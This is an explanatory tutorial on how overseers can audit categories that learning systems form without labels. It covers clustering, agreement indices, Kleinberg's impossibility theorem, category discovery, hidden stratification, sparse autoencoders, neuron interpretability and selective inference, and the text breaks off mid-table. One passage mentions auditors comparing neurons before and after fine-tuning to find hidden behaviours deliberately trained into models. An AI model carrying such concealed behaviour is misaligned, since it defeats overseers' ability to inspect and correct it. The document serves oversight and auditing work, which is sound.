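# Auditing the Categories an AI System Invents for Itself Through Unsupervised Clustering

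## How a learning system comes to have categories nobody gave it

A hospital uses software to sort patients with severe infections into four groups based on their records. No doctor defined the groups, and they have numbers instead of names. Some months later, a second program begins to recommend different treatment for patients in group 2.

Groups like these come from unsupervised learning, the branch of machine learning that works on data without labels or right answers. Its most familiar tool is clustering, which groups cases that are close by some measure of distance. Each resulting group, or cluster, is one form of self-generated category, meaning a group or feature that a learning system forms from data and that no person defined. Biologists use clustering to tell species apart, and companies use it to divide up markets (Hennig, 2015, *What are the true clusters?*). In medicine, researchers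 have used it to describe four phenotypes, or patient types, of sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection.

Other software does act on such groups. *Phenotype clustering in health care* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which researchers built 500 different clusterings of the physical states of sepsis patients. A second algorithm then learned how those states, the doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and the patients' outcomes were related, and used this to recommend treatments.

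An overseer is the developer, deployer, auditor or regulator who must approve, limit or refuse the use of a self-generated category. The overseer needs to know what groups exist, what they mean, and whether anyone may use them. For an ordinary category such as "diabetic", somebody settled the first two in writing before the system ran. For a self-generated category, the system forms the group first, and people work out what it means afterwards, if it means anything.

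### Distance and embeddings

Clustering needs a number for how unlike two cases are. If each patient is a list of measurements, the list marks a point in space, and the usual choice is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points. For patients x and y with p measurements each, it is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_p − y_p)²]

This is Pythagoras's theorem, and it works for any number of measurements.

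A neural network can convert data that does not come as a short list of comparable measurements, such as an X-ray or a doctor's note, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together, where "similar" means alike in whatever respects helped the network with its training task. Two X-rays may lie close together because both show pneumonia, or because the same machine took them. An embedding often contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and because training determines their values, no single number has to represent anything a person could name. Software can measure distances between embeddings and cluster them, just as it would with blood results.

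### k-means, step by step

The best-known clustering method is k-means. A person first chooses k, the number of groups. The loop in scikit-learn's *Clustering*, part of the user guide to a popular free software library, then runs as follows:

1. Pick k starting points, for instance k of the cases themselves. These are the first centroids.
2. Assign every case to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average position of the cases now assigned to it.
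4. Repeat the assigning and averaging until the centroids stop moving.

Six patients, numbered 1 to 6, have lab scores of 1, 2, 3.1, 4, 5 and 6. With k set to 2, k-means starts with the scores of patients 1 and 2 as the centroids. Patient 1 is alone in the first group because the other five are all nearer to the second centroid. The group averages, 1 and 4.02, become the new centroids. Patient 2's score is nearer to 1 than to 4.02, so patient 2 joins the first group, and the averages change to 1.5 and 4.525. Patient 3 is 1.6 away from the first centroid and 1.425 away from the second, so patient 3 stays in the second group and the loop ends. The final groups are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}.

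If the clustering starts with patients 1 and 6 instead, patient 3 is nearer to patient 1. The group averages are then about 2.03 and 5, and no patient changes groups after that. The final groups are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}.

So the same patients, k and rule give two different groupings. K-means is meant to minimize inertia, the sum of squared distances from each case to its centroid. The inertia is about 5.2 for the first grouping and 4.2 for the second. The first run ended in a local minimum, a result that no further step of the loop can improve. The usual remedy is to run the method from several starts and keep the grouping with the lowest inertia, here {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}.

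The remedy selects one result, but it does not address the nearly even spacing of the six scores, which leaves no gap where a boundary would naturally fall. k-means returned two groups because someone set the number of groups to two. Every clustering method that Loftus and colleagues review can return clusters where the data have no natural ones, which they count as a weakness.

The boundary also affects new patients, because software usually assigns each one to the group with the nearest stored centroid. A seventh patient with a score of 3.3 would join the low group under one of these runs and the high group under the other. If treatment depends on the group, the choice of starting points would change how this patient is treated.

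### Measuring how far two groupings agree

An overseer comparing two runs cannot match groups by number, because the numbers are arbitrary and group 0 in one run may be group 1 in the next. The standard solution is to compare pairs of cases. As Chacón and Rastrojo recount in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (2020), William Rand proposed in 1971 to measure the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, meaning that both put the two cases together or both separate them. Some of that agreement happens by chance, and Hubert and Arabie corrected for this in 1985. Their adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree no more than expected by chance.

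The formula, in the form that *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance* (2026) gives, starts from a table of overlaps. For the two k-means runs above the table is:

| | {1,2} | {3,4,5,6} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| {4,5,6} | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Let S be the number of pairs that both groupings keep together, A the number that the first keeps together, B the number that the second keeps together, and N the number of all pairs. If the group sizes stay fixed and chance alone fills the groups, S averages E = A × B / N. Then

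ARI = (S − E) / (½(A + B) − E)

Here S is 4, counting the pair 1–2 and the three pairs among patients 4, 5 and 6. A is 6, B is 7 and N is 15, so E is 42/15, or 2.8. The index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), about 0.32. Rand's original index for the same groupings is 10/15, or 0.67, which is higher mostly because it doesn't correct for chance agreement.

The index can fall below zero when two groupings agree less than chance would predict, and Chacón and Rastrojo prove that it never falls below −1/2.

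A high ARI also needs careful interpretation. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) proves that the ARI is a weighted average over clusters in which the large ones get most of the weight. Suppose that two runs on 1,000 patients each produce two groups of 490 and one group of 20. The big groups match almost perfectly, but the small groups have no patients in common. The second run splits the first run's small group evenly between its two big groups, and draws its own small group equally from the first run's big groups. The ARI is still about 0.92. If membership in the small group triggers a treatment, that value gives almost no reassurance. The ARI also measures only agreement, so it can be perfect even when both runs group patients by which machine took their X-rays.

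### What people decide before the software runs

Nobody defines the groups, but people make several decisions that shape them. The choice of variables probably matters most. Hennig gives the example of a data set containing students' marks and facts about their social background. A researcher can cluster the students by their science marks, their humanities marks, their background or all of these at once, and each choice produces groups with a different meaning. No automatic technique can determine which of these the researcher should want.

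The next decision is how to scale the variables. Loftus and colleagues compare creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, with the platelet count. Two patients with creatinine of 1.0 and 4.0 have very different kidney function, while platelet counts of 101 and 104 are practically the same. Both differences are 3, so they count equally in the Euclidean distance. Rescaling each variable to run from 0 to 1 makes the creatinine difference about 0.5 and the platelet difference about 0.01. Leaving the data unscaled is also a decision, because the variables with the widest spread then dominate the distance.

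Analysts must also decide how to handle gaps in the records. A patient may have no bilirubin result (a test of liver function) because no doctor suspected liver trouble, so the gap is itself information. Filling it with an estimate may lose that information, but if analysts mark it as missing, the groups may partly reflect doctors' habits of ordering tests. Loftus and colleagues report no consensus on what to do.

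Choosing a measure of distance means taking a view about what belongs together. A common example of k-means failing is a ball of points surrounded by a wide ring of points. A person sees a ball and a ring, but k-means with two groups puts part of the ball and part of the ring in each group. Hennig does not find this example convincing, because the largest distances in the picture are between opposite sides of the ring. If the purpose is to keep unlike cases apart, the ring is a bad group, however obvious it looks. Hennig concludes that most clustering methods implicitly define what counts as a true cluster, and that researchers should state in advance what sort of group they need.

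The number of groups, k, cannot be chosen by minimizing inertia alone, because the lowest possible inertia keeps falling as groups are added, until every case has its own group. A common way to choose k is the elbow method. *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) defines it as taking the k at which moving from k − 1 groups to k reduces the lowest possible inertia by the largest factor. For the six patients, the lowest possible inertia is 17.4 with one group, 4.2 with two, 1.4 with three, 0.9 with four and 0.4 with five. The largest factor is between one group and two, so the elbow method selects two groups. Under this definition, the method can never select one group, so a hospital that relied on it alone would not find out if its patients did not fall into groups at all.

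Such decisions matter a great deal in practice, according to Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025). In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, they cite several studies in which unsupervised results were extremely sensitive to how the data were prepared, and they add that most datasets can reasonably be prepared in more than one way. They distrust analysts who choose settings by looking at the data or by checking whether the result fits what they already believed, and they put more faith in findings that recur across many methods and settings. Hennig thinks two methods may disagree because they answer different questions, in which case recurrence is not the right test. But both Hennig and Chang's group would object to analysts who try settings until they get a grouping they like. An overseer can check for that by asking for the record of what the analysts tried.

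### Kleinberg's theorem

It would be convenient if some better method made these choices unnecessary. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that one kind of ideal method cannot exist. He treated a clustering method as a function that takes the distances between all pairs of cases and returns one division of the cases into groups. He then set three conditions, each of which sounds harmless:

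- **Scale invariance.** If one multiplies every distance by the same positive number, as in changing from centimetres to inches, the groups stay the same.
- **Richness.** For every possible way of dividing the cases, there is some set of distances for which the method returns that division.
- **Consistency.** If one shrinks distances inside the groups that the method returned and stretches distances between those groups, the method returns the same groups again.

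No method satisfies all three. Scale invariance concerns rescaling all distances at once, so it does not help with the creatinine problem, where an analyst rescales one variable but not another.

Single linkage, a simple method that repeatedly joins the two nearest groups, illustrates the conflict because it needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping when k groups remain violates richness, because the method can never return any other number of groups. Stopping when the next join would span more than a fixed distance, such as 5 units, violates scale invariance, because changing the units changes the groups. Stopping when the next join would exceed a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data satisfies both conditions but violates consistency, because stretching the distances between groups raises the largest distance and so allows joins that the rule previously blocked.

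The theorem shows that every method that returns a single division violates at least one of the conditions, so choosing a method means choosing which to give up. In that narrow sense, a grouping always reflects a choice. The theorem does not show that clustering is impossible or that any particular grouping is wrong. Kleinberg's function takes the distances as given, so the theorem does not cover the earlier decisions about variables, scaling and missing results. The case that those decisions matter rests on examples like Hennig's.

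Later authors have mostly criticized consistency. Shrinking the distances inside a group can turn it into two tight knots with a gap between them. A sensible method might then report two groups instead of one, but consistency forbids this. *Measures of Clustering Quality*, by Ackerman and Ben-David, attributes the impossibility largely to Kleinberg's formalism. It applies the conditions to scores of how good a grouping is, rather than to clustering methods. Consistency then requires only that a helpful change not lower the old grouping's score, and another grouping may overtake it. The conditions are compatible in this form, and the paper gives several scores that meet them.

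Cohen-Addad and colleagues keep the conditions on methods but require consistency only where the number of groups chosen by the elbow method stays the same. Single linkage then meets the conditions. They prove that k-means does too when every case lies more than 5.3 times as far from any other group's centre as from its own, and no group is more than one and a half times the size of another. Patient data rarely meet these requirements; Loftus and colleagues describe the boundaries between patient types as often indistinct.

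The newest reply, *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026), considers methods that return a tree of groups within groups instead of a single division. A tree can keep the original group and show the two new knots inside it. Infinitely many of these methods satisfy versions of all three conditions at once. Many of them are incompatible with one another, but any finite number of them share a backbone of sufficiently well-separated groups. This is encouraging for an overseer because it suggests that sharply separated groups depend much less on the choice of method than blurred ones do. But a hospital that wants exactly four groups still has to cut the tree somewhere. The tree and the cutting rule together return a single division, so Kleinberg's theorem applies again.

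### Clusters, latent groups and learned features

The categories so far have been explicit clusters, where software gives each case a group number. Some methods also produce a rule for assigning new cases. K-means, for example, assigns each new case to the nearest centroid. Other methods produce no such rule. One is DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points, and scikit-learn's documentation lists it as not designed for new, unseen data. If a hospital assigns new patients to groups from a method like this, someone has added a rule, and the overseer should ask to see it.

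A latent group is harder to spot. A network trained to predict hospital readmission, for example, may place certain patients close together in its embedding without anyone having run a clustering method, so no file lists the group's members. The network's later stages can still respond differently to that region of the embedding, which gives those patients different predictions. An auditor usually has to cluster the embeddings to see the group, and the result depends partly on the auditor's choice of k and distance measure. The boundary the auditor finds may therefore reflect those choices more than the model.

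The remaining form is the feature that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. An SAE is a second network that people train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. Suppose that the activity at one layer, for one input, is a list of numbers x. The SAE computes a strength for each of m features, f₁ to f_m, where m is usually much larger than the length of x, and rebuilds the list as

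x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, and b is a constant. In the basic version, training minimizes the sum of the rebuilding error, ‖x − x̂‖², and a penalty on feature strengths, λ(f₁ + … + f_m). The penalty drives most strengths to zero for any given input. Researchers then look at the inputs that strongly activate a feature and try to work out what they have in common.

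Unlike k-means clusters, SAE features can overlap. k-means puts each patient in exactly one group, but an input can activate dozens of features at once, each to its own degree. A discharge letter in Dutch about a broken hip might activate one feature for Dutch, another for fractures and a third for the layout of letters.

These features still raise the same questions for an overseer as clusters do. Nobody defined them, so people have to work out what they mean afterwards and can get it wrong. The number of features m and the penalty λ, both set by people, shape the features much as k shapes clusters. A second training run can also produce a partly different set. People can act on features too. If an engineer has the system flag every input on which feature 2,117 exceeds some threshold, the feature divides the inputs into flagged and unflagged, and whoever approves the system needs to know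 what the flagged inputs have in common.

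## Finding the categories and tracing what they affect

An overseer cannot rule on a category without knowing it exists, so an inventory should list latent groups as well as clusters with a stored number. It should also record which decisions depend on each category.

### Clusters with a stored number

The easiest categories to list are clusters that someone made on purpose, because the team that ran the software should have the records. The overseer should ask for:

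- the group number of every case, and the date on which the software assigned it
- the centroids, with the variables, the scaling and the treatment of missing results
- the algorithm, its version and its settings, including the number of groups and the starting points
- the date of fitting, and the hospitals and years that the data came from
- every program, report and member of staff that receives the group number

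Interpreting the centroids requires knowing how the data were scaled. If creatinine results from 0 to 6 were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a centroid value of 0.5 corresponds to a result of 3. If a later refit used results from 0 to 12, the same 0.5 corresponds to a result of 6.

With these records, the overseer can reassign every case to its nearest centroid and compare the results with the stored group numbers. Mismatches may mean that someone refitted the clusters without updating the old assignments. "Group 2" would then mean different things for patients admitted in March and in June.

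Finding every person and program that uses the group numbers takes the most work. A programmer may have copied the group number into another table under a different name, or used it to train a risk score in which it no longer appears. Database logs show which programs read the number, but not what a nurse does after seeing it on a screen. In the sepsis project that Loftus and colleagues describe, an overseer who read only the clustering code would not learn that a second algorithm based treatment advice on the groups.

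### Systems that open new categories while they run

The inventory goes out of date if the software can add categories after approval. In *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022), Vaze and colleagues set out a research version of this problem. A system receives a set of images, only some of them labelled by class, and must assign a class to each of the others. Some of the unlabelled images belong to classes with no labelled examples, so the system must also estimate how many classes there are.

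As *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) points out, the task doesn't define what a category is. This matters little when the new data need the same level of detail as the labels. But if a hospital's labels distinguish only pneumonia from heart failure, they don't determine whether a new set of lung infections should be one category or five. *Video Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) still describes the task the same way, with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one.

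In that set-up the system has all the unlabelled data from the start. But hospital patients arrive one at a time, and software may have to assign each one to a category immediately. Researchers call this on-the-fly category discovery. The simplest rule measures the distance from a new case to the nearest centroid. If the distance is above a threshold, the case starts a new category. Otherwise it joins the nearest category, and that category's centroid moves to the new average.

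The six patients from the k-means example have scores of 1, 2, 3.1, 4, 5 and 6. With a threshold of 1.5, patient 1 starts a category and patient 2 joins it, which puts the centroid at 1.5. Patient 3 is 1.6 from that centroid and starts a second category, which patients 4 and 5 join. Patient 6 starts a third. If the same patients arrive in reverse order, the categories are {4,5,6}, {2,3} and {1}, so patient 3 is grouped with patient 2 instead of patients 4 and 5. In the original order, a threshold of 2 gives two categories, and a threshold of 0.5 gives each patient a separate one.

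Real systems can go badly wrong here. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PACO*, report that one version of an older method, SMILE, sorted photographs of 196 car models into 2,953 categories. They blame the reliance on a single threshold, and their own system, PACO, makes the decision in stages:

1. It compares the image with the known classes. If the image is much closer to one known class than to the runner-up, it joins a known class. If it resembles none of them, only categories that the system has created are candidates. In between, every category is a candidate.
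2. Where created categories are candidates, the image joins the best match if the match is strong enough.
3. If not, the system scores the created categories again, now taking account of their size and how tightly their members cluster. It opens a new category only if the best of these scores is also too low.

Tang and colleagues set the thresholds using labelled images. For stage 2, they measure how well each image matches the known classes with and without its true class included, and choose the threshold that best separates the two sets of scores. For stage 3, they present known classes as if they were new. The first image of each class should start a category, and later images of that class should join it.

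Gu, Teng and He (2026), in *DP-BOA*, object to treating a new category as a fallback for when nothing else fits. Their method scores both options and takes the highest score:

existing category k: n_k × p(z | k)

new category: α × p(z | new)

Here z is the image's embedding and n_k is the number of images already in category k. The density p(z | k) measures how well z fits the spread of that category's members, and p(z | new) measures how well it fits a typical unseen category, estimated from the labelled classes. The constant α sets how readily new categories appear. As a category gains members, its density becomes more concentrated, so its boundary adjusts without anyone resetting a threshold. The factor n_k favours large categories, which suggests that a rare patient type close to a common one might not easily get its own category.

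This method still depends on settings that people choose. On photographs of birds, raising one of these settings, which shapes p(z | new), from 5 to 50 lowers overall accuracy from 55.4% to 39.9%. Gu and colleagues give a rule for choosing this setting that avoids most of the loss.

The table below gives results from Tang and colleagues for SMILE and PACO, and from Gu and colleagues for DP-BOA. Evaluators compute accuracy by pairing each created category with at most one true class, using the pairing that counts the most images as correct.

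| Method | Categories for 200 bird species | Accuracy on new species | Categories for 196 car models | Accuracy on new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE (32-bit) | 2,146 | 15.0% | 2,953 | 9.9% |
| PACO | 194 | 41.0% | 367 | 39.0% |
| DP-BOA | 175 | 51.6% | 177 | 19.7% |

DP-BOA came close to the right number of car models but placed fewer than one in five images of new models correctly. PACO created almost twice as many categories as there are models, yet it was right about twice as often. A plausible number of categories is weak evidence that the categories are accurate. These errors could be measured because the photographs have agreed labels, which patient records seldom have.

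The created categories also change as they gain members. When Gu and colleagues stopped updating the categories during the test, accuracy on new bird species fell from 51.6% to 27.0%. The method works well only if its definitions change with use, so an overseer who approves a category cannot be sure what it will contain later. To audit a system like this, the overseer needs dated copies of the centroids or their equivalent, and a log of when each category was created, which case triggered it and what thresholds applied.

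### Hidden groups inside a labelled class

A classifier with fixed, human-defined classes can still contain latent groups. They matter most when the classifier fails on one of them, because an average can hide the failure. Suppose a classifier makes errors on 4% of 950 patients and on 60% of another 50. That is 38 plus 30 errors among 1,000 patients, and the overall accuracy of 93.2% would not reveal the second group.

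Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification. In their best-known example, many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show patients who already have a chest drain, so a classifier can score well by recognizing drains and still miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

An auditor can search for such groups without knowing in advance what they are. Researchers call this slice discovery. The auditor runs the classifier on labelled test cases, saves the embeddings, clusters them within each class and computes the error rate of each cluster. GEORGE, an early method, clusters the classifier's own embeddings and then retrains the classifier to do better on its worst cluster. Domino, a later method, uses embeddings from a model trained on images and text together. It also includes the labels and the classifier's predictions in the clustering, so cases with similar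 errors tend to be grouped together. Some auditors cluster explanations of the predictions instead of embeddings.

The choice of embedding limits what an auditor can find. If the classifier's embedding barely separates patients with drains from patients without them, clustering it will not separate them either. An embedding from another model may separate them, but it may also show groups that do not affect the classifier's predictions.

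Chance can also make a cluster look worse than it is. If 20 clusters of 50 patients each all have a true error rate of 10%, the probability that at least one will show an error rate of 18% or more is about 70%. An auditor who looks for the worst cluster will often find one that looks bad, and should measure its error rate again on new cases before believing it.

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, used written descriptions to search for hidden groups. A vision-language model, which takes an image and writes text about it, wrote several descriptions of each image. A second model scored how well each description fitted its own image compared with the other images in the batch. "A patch of skin" would score badly in a set of skin photographs because it fits all of them. Xiang and colleagues then trained the first model on unlabelled nature photographs, making it more likely to produce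 descriptions like the high-scoring ones, and applied it to images of skin lesions.

The descriptions revealed coloured calibration patches that appeared mostly beside benign lesions. A classifier trained on these images could learn that a patch means "benign", which is dangerous when the lesion is malignant. When S²COPE flagged an image as containing a patch, it was right 95.5% of the time, and it caught 83.4% of the images that had one. Removing the flagged images from the training set and retraining the classifier reduced the rate of patch-induced errors on malignant images from 74.9% to 59.9%. The improvement suggests that the classifier had relied on the patches. Most of the problem remained, possibly in part because S²COPE missed about one in six patched images, which stayed in the training set.

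### Learned features and single neurons

The inventory can also include the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. The basic version uses the penalty λ to keep few features active, while other versions allow only a fixed number to be active at once. Both produce a catalogue of numbered features, each listed with the inputs that activate it most strongly and sometimes a name added later. Early catalogues covered very small models. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

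Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, describe typical catalogues as large and unordered, with no clear link between an entry for tennis and one for tennis rackets. They tested SAEs trained to encourage such links and found that a fault called absorption systematically undermines these links. In absorption, a specific feature switches off the general feature that should be active alongside it.

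The training objective makes this likely. Suppose a picture of a tennis racket produces the activity t + r, where t is the direction for tennis and r is the direction for rackets. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Two features with strength 1 each rebuild this activity perfectly, at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between t and r also rebuilds it perfectly, but its strength is √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The objective therefore favors a single "tennis racket" feature, which leaves the "tennis" feature inactive. An overseer who listed every input that activates "tennis" would then miss the pictures of tennis rackets. Similarly, in a hospital system, a feature for infection could be inactive on the letters that mention sepsis.

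Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, cite evidence that SAEs find similarly clean-looking features in untrained language models. A tidy catalogue of features may therefore reflect less of what a model has learned than it appears to.

These weaknesses have revived the older idea of using the network's own neurons as the entries. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Neurons are already part of the model, so nobody has to train a second network or choose how many features to have. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts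 with the same neurons.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He thinks most apparent mixtures are a single meaning that has branched out. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as "one thing". Choosing the number of clusters involves much the same difficulty.

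Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic in November by looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the Gospel writer. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but in both cases it pushes the output towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not rule out neurons that contribute different concepts on different occasions.

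Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives another argument for neurons. The researchers examined a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token, or small piece of text, to a few of many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these sub-networks, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

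*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, since grouping the tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. A router also sorts inputs into groups that nobody defined.

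It seems increasingly likely that single neurons have clear meanings, but this is of limited help to an overseer, because a person can't review a decision that involves 286,000 of them. Neurons do give the overseer a catalogue to search immediately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So an overseer who already has examples of a worrying category should probably train a classifier, and use neurons or SAE features to look for categories that nobody has thought of.

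### Testing whether a category is used

Listing a category does not show that anything depends on it. To find out, the overseer changes the category, holds everything else fixed and measures how much the output changes. Let f(x, g) be the risk score that a program gives to a patient with record x and group number g. The overseer replaces each patient's group number g_i with another one, g′_i, and computes the average change over n patients:

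effect = (1/n) × Σ |f(x_i, g′_i) − f(x_i, g_i)|

If the output is a yes-or-no decision, coded 1 or 0, the effect is the share of patients whose decision changes. One way to choose the new numbers is to shuffle the existing ones among the patients, which keeps the group sizes the same. If the program's output varies by chance, the overseer should also run the program twice on unchanged records to measure that variation.

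In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) use this sort of test on an image classifier that learns its own concepts. The classifier marks each concept as present or absent, and the test randomly flips these marks with increasing probability. If the classifier relies on its concepts, its accuracy should fall as more marks are flipped.

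Accuracy alone can miss an effect. Suppose that shuffling the sepsis groups changes the recommended treatment for 40 patients, 20 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, even though the group number affected all 40 recommendations. The overseer should therefore also count how many outputs change.

A category may still influence the program's output even if changing a patient's group number has no effect. If software computed the groups from lab results that the program also receives, the program may have learned to draw much the same boundary from those results. The overseer can test for this by adjusting the lab results of patients near the boundary so that they cross it. A sudden jump in the output there would suggest that the program treats the groups differently.

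Large effects can mislead too, because swapping may create patients who could not exist, such as one with healthy kidneys in a group whose members all have kidney failure. The training data included no such patients, so the program's output for them may be arbitrary. Swapping numbers only between patients with similar records reduces the problem.

A latent category has no number to swap, so the auditor has to change the model's internal activity. Nalagatla and colleagues do this with language models, whose activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers. They define a concept as a set of positions in that list where related words share the same pattern of plus and minus signs. When they flipped a concept's signs while the model was running, the model's raw scores for the concept's words fell by an average of 5 to 22, depending on the model. Flipping a different set of positions, or a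 random one, had no such effect. The auditor needs these controls to show that this category in particular was responsible, because damage to any part of a network might change its output.

The effect appeared only when they flipped more than about 200 to 500 positions together. An auditor who tested one position at a time would have wrongly concluded that none mattered. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

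### Why a readable category may have no effect

Auditors often show that a category is present by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read it from the embedding. A successful probe shows only that the information is there. Suppose that a network represents each X-ray by two numbers, h₁ for the severity of disease and h₂ for the machine that took the image, and computes

risk = 3h₁ + 0h₂

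A probe can identify the machine perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ never changes the risk because its weight is zero. Training improves a network's predictions but may do little to remove information they don't need, so embeddings can contain a good deal that later stages don't use.

Nalagatla and colleagues found a version of this in real models. They ranked the positions in a model's activity by how well each one reveals a concept, and again by how strongly each one drives the model to produce it. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 means no relation. De Santis and colleagues' classifier for bird photographs detected a learned concept that corresponds to tree trunks, but that concept was less relevant to identifying the species than the concepts for wings and for eyes and beaks.

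An auditor who finds that an embedding reveals patients' ethnicity or hospital has a reason to run the swap test, but has not shown that the model's decisions depend on either. The finding still matters if anyone else receives the embeddings, because another program could use the information.

### What each kind of access leaves undetected

An overseer who can only submit cases and see the outputs can still run the swap test if the group number is one of the submitted fields. The overseer can also compare error rates between groups that somebody already suspects. A latent group that nobody has thought of will probably stay hidden, as will a category that matters only for rare patients missing from the test cases.

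An overseer who has the embeddings can cluster the cases and find groups that nobody suspected. To learn whether those groups influence any decision, the overseer also needs to be able to alter the embeddings and run the rest of the network on them. Embeddings from one layer may miss a group that forms at another layer.

Full access to the weights lets the overseer intervene at any layer, train an SAE and examine single neurons. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning (additional training). This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. The comparison requires the original model, which a hospital that buys software may not have.

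Even full access to the weights does not show what happens outside the model. If nurses see patients in group 2 first, or a billing program reads the group number, the overseer will learn this only from the staff and the hospital's records.

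## Testing whether a category is more than an accident of the method

A category can affect treatment even if the patients do not fall into groups at all. Suppose that 100 patients have lab scores spread evenly from 0 to 100: 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5. With k set to 2, k-means cuts them at 50, and the group averages are 25 and 75. An analyst might then compare the groups with a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages. The standard deviation within each group is about 14.6, so

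t = (75 − 25) / [14.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)] ≈ 17

If the groups had been fixed in advance, chance would produce a value this large less than once in 10³⁰ tries. But these data contain no groups. The patients at 49.5 and 50.5 are on opposite sides of the boundary, yet they are as close together as any other two neighbours.

### Using the same data twice

The t-test misleads here because k-means forms groups that are far apart, which guarantees a large difference. Splitting a hundred scores from a single bell curve down the middle gives a t of about 13. Statisticians call it "double use of data" when an analyst forms a hypothesis from data and then tests it on the same data. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) reports that this mistake is built into Seurat, a popular program for analysing gene activity in single cells.

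Splitting the data does not help. An analyst could cluster every second patient and then assign the other 50 patients to the nearer centroid. Those patients would also be divided at a score of about 50, with group averages of about 25 and 75 and a t of about 12. The analyst has again used the patients' scores to group them and then tested whether the groups' scores differ.

The correction that Gao and colleagues propose is called selective inference. It compares the observed gap between two cluster centres only with other data sets in which the method would have returned the same two clusters:

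p = P(gap at least as large as observed | the method returns these two clusters)

To be computable, the test holds everything else about the data fixed and varies only the gap between the two clusters. In effect, it moves them closer together or further apart along the line between their centres and works out at which gaps the clustering method would still return them.

Suppose the observed gap is 3 standard errors. Between two groups fixed in advance, chance would produce a gap that large 0.27% of the time. If the method returns these clusters only when the gap is at least 2.8, which happens by chance 0.51% of the time, the corrected p-value is 0.27/0.51, or about 0.53, so the gap is unremarkable. If the method returns them at any gap above 1, which happens by chance 31.7% of the time, the corrected p-value is about 0.009. The corrected p-value is therefore small only when the gap between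 the clusters is much larger than the minimum gap at which the method returns them.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the correction to k-means by counting only data sets that give the same assignments at every step of the algorithm. In 2,000 simulated data sets with no real differences, the ordinary test raised far too many false alarms and the corrected one did not. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts the method to one variable at a time, so a hospital could test whether two patient groups really differ in creatinine.

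These tests assume bell-shaped noise with the same spread for every patient, and the extra conditions make real differences harder to detect. A small corrected p-value is evidence that the two clusters have different true averages, but not that they are separate types of patient. If patients vary smoothly from mildly to severely ill, the milder half and the sicker half have different averages, so the test can correctly report a difference even though there is no gap between them.

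### Five tests and what they show

An overseer therefore needs other evidence that the groups are more than a product of the method. The usual approach is to change one thing at a time and see whether the groups still appear.

| Test | What changes | Passing shows | Failing shows |
|---|---|---|---|
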